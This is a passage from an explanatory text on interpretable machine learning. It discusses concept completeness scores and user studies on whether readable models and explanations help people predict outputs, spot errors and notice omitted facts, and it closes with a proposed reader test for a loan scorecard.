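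(best accuracy from the concepts − chance) / (accuracy of the original model − chance).

If the original model is right 90% of the time, guessing is right 50%, and predicting from the concepts alone is right 82%, completeness is (82 − 50) / (90 − 50), or 0.8. Espinosa Zarlenga expresses a similar idea as I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0, meaning that the image X adds almost no information about the answer Y once the concepts C are known.

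Completeness is a property of the whole list of concepts, and omitting one concept can reduce it to zero. Suppose there are ten concepts, each independently present half the time, and the answer is yes if an odd number are present. The full list has a completeness of 1, but any nine concepts have a completeness of 0, because the tenth is equally likely to change the answer or leave it alone. Each concept would also appear useless if tested on its own.

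A low completeness score is a clear warning, but a high one can result from leakage. In the knee example, with chance at 50%, the true "bone spur" concept has a completeness of 0.75, while the network's leaky score for the same concept has a completeness of 1, even though the joint space is still missing from the list. De Santis and colleagues cite a finding that models can do about as well with random words in place of their concepts, so even perfect completeness is not evidence that the concepts are named correctly. A builder should calculate completeness from true yes-or-no labels wherever they exist.

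The score also depends on the test cases. For robots with familiar feet, the list of six foot shapes was almost as good as the true concepts, and the gap appeared only with unfamiliar feet. Yeh and colleagues also use a neural network with 500 hidden units to estimate the best accuracy. A short tree or scorecard may be unable to use the same concepts as effectively. A tree, for example, needs hundreds of conditions to compare two heights.

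Finally, the score compares the concepts with a particular model, so a list can score 1 and still omit a fact the model never received, such as Ana's hospital stay.

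## Testing whether readers understand what the model leaves out

A completeness score can't show whether readers know what the model's list of concepts leaves out. Researchers have run experiments on whether readable models and explanations give people a false sense of understanding.

A reader of Ana's scorecard could have three separate abilities. *Predicting the output* means working out that Ana will score 30 points and the lender will decline her. *Noticing an odd case* means spotting an applicant whose score is probably misleading, such as a 25-year-old recorded as having lived at the same address for 30 years. *Naming what is absent* means pointing out that the card leaves out why a payment was late.

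### Pricing apartments with an open or hidden model

The largest set of experiments is by Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. They recruited 3,800 people online to estimate the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood, with help from a linear model. Everyone with a model saw the same eight facts about each apartment. Some people had a model with two features and others had one with all eight. Some could see the model's weights, while for others it was a black box. The two-feature model was

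price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

The eight-feature model kept these weights and added six features, including the number of bedrooms. Both models explained 82% of the variation in prices. After rounding, they gave the same prediction for all but one apartment, so differences in people's answers came almost entirely from how the team presented the model.

In the first experiment, people practised on ten apartments and then saw twelve new ones. For each new apartment they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. Later experiments changed parts of this design.

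| Experiment | People recruited | Main change | Predicting the model's output | Following the model on ordinary apartments | Correcting it on an odd apartment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | None | Open two-feature model was easiest | No significant difference | Worse with open models |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten | Open two-feature model was easiest | No significant difference | Worse with open models |
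| 3 | 1,000 | People priced every apartment before seeing the model | Not tested | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Some people received a warning about odd apartments | Not tested | Not tested | Worse with open models, unless people received the warning |

The column on following the model compares the open two-feature version with the eight-feature black box. People would have been more accurate on average if they had simply accepted the predictions. In the first experiment, people with the open two-feature model reported slightly more confidence in it, but they didn't follow it any more closely.

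Showing people the weights of the eight-feature model had no such benefit for prediction. In the first two experiments, the people who saw them all were the worst at guessing the model's output, and their own price estimates were less accurate than those of the other groups with a model. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) found a similar pattern when 1,000 people worked through models by hand. The more operations a model required, the less accurately people calculated its output or predicted how a change in the input would affect it. Both studies support keeping a model short if people need to predict what it will do.

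### The apartment with three bathrooms

To test whether people could notice an odd case, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues invented an apartment of 726 square feet with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two-feature model values it at

3 × $350,000 + 726 × $1,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000.

The predicted price is too high because a third bathroom adds little to an apartment with one bedroom. The two-feature model can't account for this because the number of bedrooms isn't one of its inputs. The eight-feature model does include bedrooms, but it adds up the separate effect of each feature and has no feature for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. Anyone who could see the weights could see the cause of the error. Yet in the first two experiments, people with open models stayed closer to the inflated price than people with black boxes did.

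The team also used a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. It had sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model valued it at $1,190,000. People who had no model estimated its price more accurately than people who had one. The effect of showing the weights was less clear for this apartment. People who saw the weights made larger errors than people who had the model without them, but their estimates weren't significantly closer to the model's prediction.

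Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the weights gave people so much to look at that they overlooked the apartment itself. The third experiment fits this explanation, since people had studied each apartment before they saw a model. The fourth does too, since the warning removed the difference between open and hidden models. But the warning told people that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual and asked them to take it into account. The fourth experiment therefore shows that people can use such a hint, but not whether they would have found the problem alone.

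The team proposes training a second model to flag unusual cases. That could work for the apartment, because both room counts are on record. It wouldn't help Ana, because her recorded features aren't unusual.

A readable model may also influence how people make their own estimates. In a pilot for the third experiment, people priced each apartment before seeing the model's prediction for it, but those with the open two-feature model already gave prices closer to the model's. They had probably learned the two weights from earlier apartments and started using them. This is useful when the model is right, but people who use its weights may also overlook whatever it leaves out.

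### The illusion of explanatory depth

Rozenblit and Keil described a more general form of overconfidence, which they called the *illusion of explanatory depth*. They found that people think they understand everyday devices and natural phenomena until someone asks for an explanation, and then lower their ratings of their own knowledge. This probably happens partly because people who can name the parts of a system assume they know how the parts work together, and partly because it is hard to tell what a complete explanation would contain.

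A scorecard's arithmetic shows readers exactly how the parts combine, which protects them from the first of these mistakes. They can still make the second, because the card doesn't show what a complete account of the applicant would contain.

*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) looked for the illusion in people who used SHAP values to study a model of loan defaults. A researcher supervised 40 participants by video, and another 107 took part online unsupervised. At each stage, participants rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7.

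| Stage | Average rating, supervised | Average rating, online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | Not measured | 4.33 |
| After exploring the SHAP values | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After a test of eight questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

In the test, people had to predict the model's output. The supervised group got 2.85 questions right on average and the online group 2.66, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. Both groups had therefore learned something, but much less than their ratings implied.

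The supervised group's first drop in ratings is the best evidence for the illusion, because nobody had yet told them how well they were doing. The online group's ratings hardly moved until people saw their results, and anyone might feel less sure after failing a test. The online group had also spent less than half as long exploring the explanations, 3.8 minutes compared with 9.8. The model was a random forest of 100 trees, so these people were interpreting summaries of a model that nobody could read in full. People with a ten-line scorecard would probably do much better on the same test, but Chromik and colleagues didn't study whether they would also be better at judging the card's limits.

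### Judging a model by the names of its features

People may also decide whether to trust a model by checking its list of features for anything objectionable. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) examined a model that predicted whether defendants would flee or reoffend if released on bail. The model used race and gender, the two features that 47 law students most wanted to exclude when they reviewed the 37 available. It did not use the two they most wanted to include, which were past time in jail and past failures to appear in court.

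Later, 41 of the students each saw either the model itself or one of three explanations of it. Each explanation matched at least 97% of the model's predictions, so all three were about equally faithful by that measure. The students then said whether they would trust the model enough to use it.

| What the student saw | Race and gender named | Jail record and missed court dates named | Would trust the model |
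|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 9.1% |
| Explanation with all four features | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| Explanation with none of the four | No | No | 70% |
| Explanation with only the acceptable two | No | Yes | 88% |

Trust was more than nine times as high when the explanation named acceptable features that correlate with the sensitive ones. Each group had only about ten people, so one different answer would change a group's percentage by about ten points. The difference between 70% and 88% is therefore unreliable, but the gap between about 10% and at least 70% is too large to dismiss. In their written reasons, the students also referred mainly to whether race and gender appeared.

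An accurate scorecard doesn't misstate its features in this way, but a reader who judged it as the students did would still approve one that leaves out race and uses proxies for it. Lakkaraju and Bastani let six other students ask how the model treated people of different races or genders, and only one trusted it. The group was very small, but the result fits the case for comparing outcomes by group as well as reading the feature list.

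The experiment measured trust but none of the three abilities. The review *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports a similar result for reliance from a much larger experiment by Bansal and colleagues. Among more than 1,500 participants, those who saw explanations were more likely to accept a model's recommendations even when the recommendations were wrong. People working with the model still did better than the model alone. The review also cites a survey that found user studies often disagree about whether explanations improve trust, understanding or performance.

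### Knowing what an explanation doesn't show

In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) came closest to testing whether readers can name what a model leaves out. They showed 200 people explanations of a logistic regression or a decision tree that predicted the risk of a disease. Each person saw four kinds of explanation and judged two statements about each. One statement could be judged true or false from the explanation. For the other, the correct answer was always "cannot infer from the explanation".

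For example, one explanation was a bar chart of how important each feature was to the model. Readers could use the bars to check a statement that glucose was the most important feature, but not a statement that a higher body mass index would raise the predicted risk, because the bars showed the size of an effect and not its direction. The importance scores for Rotterdam's welfare model had the same limitation.

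| Explanation | Correct on what it showed |
|---|---|
| Chart of how two features change the prediction for one person | 85% |
| Bar chart of feature importance | 68% |
| Smallest change that would reverse the prediction | 53% |
| The whole model, as a tree or an equation | 50% |

People did best on statements about what the explanations did not show when they saw the description of the smallest change, but even then only 39% answered correctly. Guessing among the three possible answers would give 33%. The two charts that people understood best were among those they most often read too much into. "Cannot infer" was the right answer to four of the eight statements, but people chose it less than twice on average.

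People who read too much into the bar chart or the full model were more confident than people who recognised its limits. Those who scored well on what the explanations showed were no better at recognising what was missing. This is good evidence that understanding an explanation and recognising what it leaves out are separate abilities, and that a builder can't infer one from a test of the other.

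Most of the participants knew little or nothing about machine learning, and people with more education did somewhat better. Xuan and colleagues asked about facts about the model that a display left out. They didn't ask which facts about a patient the model had never received, so someone could have answered every question correctly without thinking of Ana's hospital stay.

*Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (2022) describes an online experiment on *unobservables*, features that may affect the outcome but are unavailable to the model. Prompts about these features changed how people combined the missing facts with the model's output, but did not necessarily improve their predictions. The effect also depended on how much people already knew about the subject. A reader who learns that a card ignores hospital stays still has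 to judge how much a hospital stay should matter.

### Where readable models helped people find errors

Experts have found serious errors by reading models, as doctors did with the asthma rule. In the apartment experiments, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could see that their model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so they knew how to design an apartment it would misprice. They point out that this would have been harder with a black box. They were looking for a weakness and had plenty of time, while their participants were trying to price one apartment after another. A readable model may therefore be more useful for planned inspections than for routine decisions.

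Ordinary users can also do better than a faulty model. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) trained an explainable boosting machine on too little data, so that some of its curves were implausible. One showed demand for rental bikes rising in high winds. In a pilot study, 42 people with work experience in business decisions studied the curves, practised on 16 cases, and then predicted rentals for new ones. Their average error was 99 bikes, compared with 121 for the model.

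The team tested separately whether people understood the model and whether they could find its errors. People answered 48% of questions about the model's behaviour correctly, compared with 20% for guessing. In 33% of cases, they picked out the range of values where the model was badly wrong, compared with 17% for guessing.

These conditions were unusually favourable. The team told people in advance that the model was unreliable, and gave them the true number of rentals after each practice case. The model got half of those cases badly wrong. Everyone saw the curves, so the pilot can't separate the effect of the curves from the effects of feedback or common sense about the weather. The faults involved features that were among the model's inputs, so people could find them without having to name a missing feature.

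*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) compares people who saw a transparent model of bike demand with people who didn't. Those who saw it had lower average errors, whether or not they could adjust its predictions, but this comparison is only descriptive. Someone who notices that a model omits something can correct for it only if they are allowed to change the predictions. In this study, people who could change them freely had an average error of 100, compared with 128 for people who couldn't change them at all.

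The table shows which abilities the main experiments tested.

| Study | Predicting the output | Noticing an odd case or error | Naming what is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Slack and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Chromik and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Lakkaraju and Bastani | No | No | No |
| Xuan and colleagues | Partly | No | Partly: gaps in the display |
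| *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* | No | No | No: prompts raised the missing facts |
| Kruschel and colleagues | Partly | Yes | No |

### A proposed test for readers

A builder could test the missing ability directly. The proposed procedure below combines parts of these studies and is not an established method.

1. Find a fact that the model omits and that affects the outcome. Past case notes may contain one, along with what happened afterwards.
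2. Write pairs of case files with identical features, and therefore identical scores. In one file the omitted fact matters, as when all of an applicant's late payments fell during a hospital stay. In the other it doesn't, because the hospital stay came a year after the late payments.
3. Include cases that go the other way, where the omitted fact should turn an approval into a refusal.
4. Divide the readers at random. One group sees each file with its score, and the other also sees the scorecard.
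5. Record whether each reader overrides the score, in which direction, and why.
6. Give a separate group only the scorecard, and ask them to list relevant facts that it ignores.

The earlier steps test whether readers act on an omitted fact when they can see it. The last step tests whether readers can name what the model leaves out. It needs separate readers because the question could prompt people to look for omissions in the files.

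The pairs are necessary because a reader who overrides every score would catch every omission. What counts is how much more often people override when the fact matters. Hypothetical results might look like this:

| Group | Overrides when the fact matters | Overrides when it doesn't | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| File and score | 45% | 15% | 30 points |
| File, score and scorecard | 30% | 10% | 20 points |

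In this example, showing the card made people less likely to act on a fact that it left out. With 100 readers in each group, each judging one pair, the 10-point gap would have a standard error of about 8 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. With 400 readers in each group, the standard error would be about 4 points. Few lenders employ that many loan officers, so each reader would have to judge several pairs. Adding pairs reduces the standard error less than adding readers does, because one person's answers tend to be similar.

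If the card makes readers less alert, the lender could try two changes based on the apartment experiments: having staff record their own judgement before they see the score, or hiding the points until someone asks for them. It could also list known omissions on the card, though the experiment on unobservables gives reason to test whether that improves decisions. Testing each change requires a new set of files, since readers will remember the old ones.

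The readers should be the people who will use the model. Zytek and colleagues distinguish decision makers from the people affected by a decision, who rarely know much about machine learning and often lack expertise in the subject too. Applicants who receive only a refusal notice, as Earnest's did, would need a different test based on the notice. The files should be as long as real ones, with the omitted fact where staff would normally find it, because readers could hardly miss a hospital stay in a two-line file.

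The builder can write files only about omissions somebody has already thought of, so good results don't show that readers would catch others. The written reasons may partly make up for this. If several loan officers override a score because of something the builder never planned to test, the builder has a new candidate feature to investigate.
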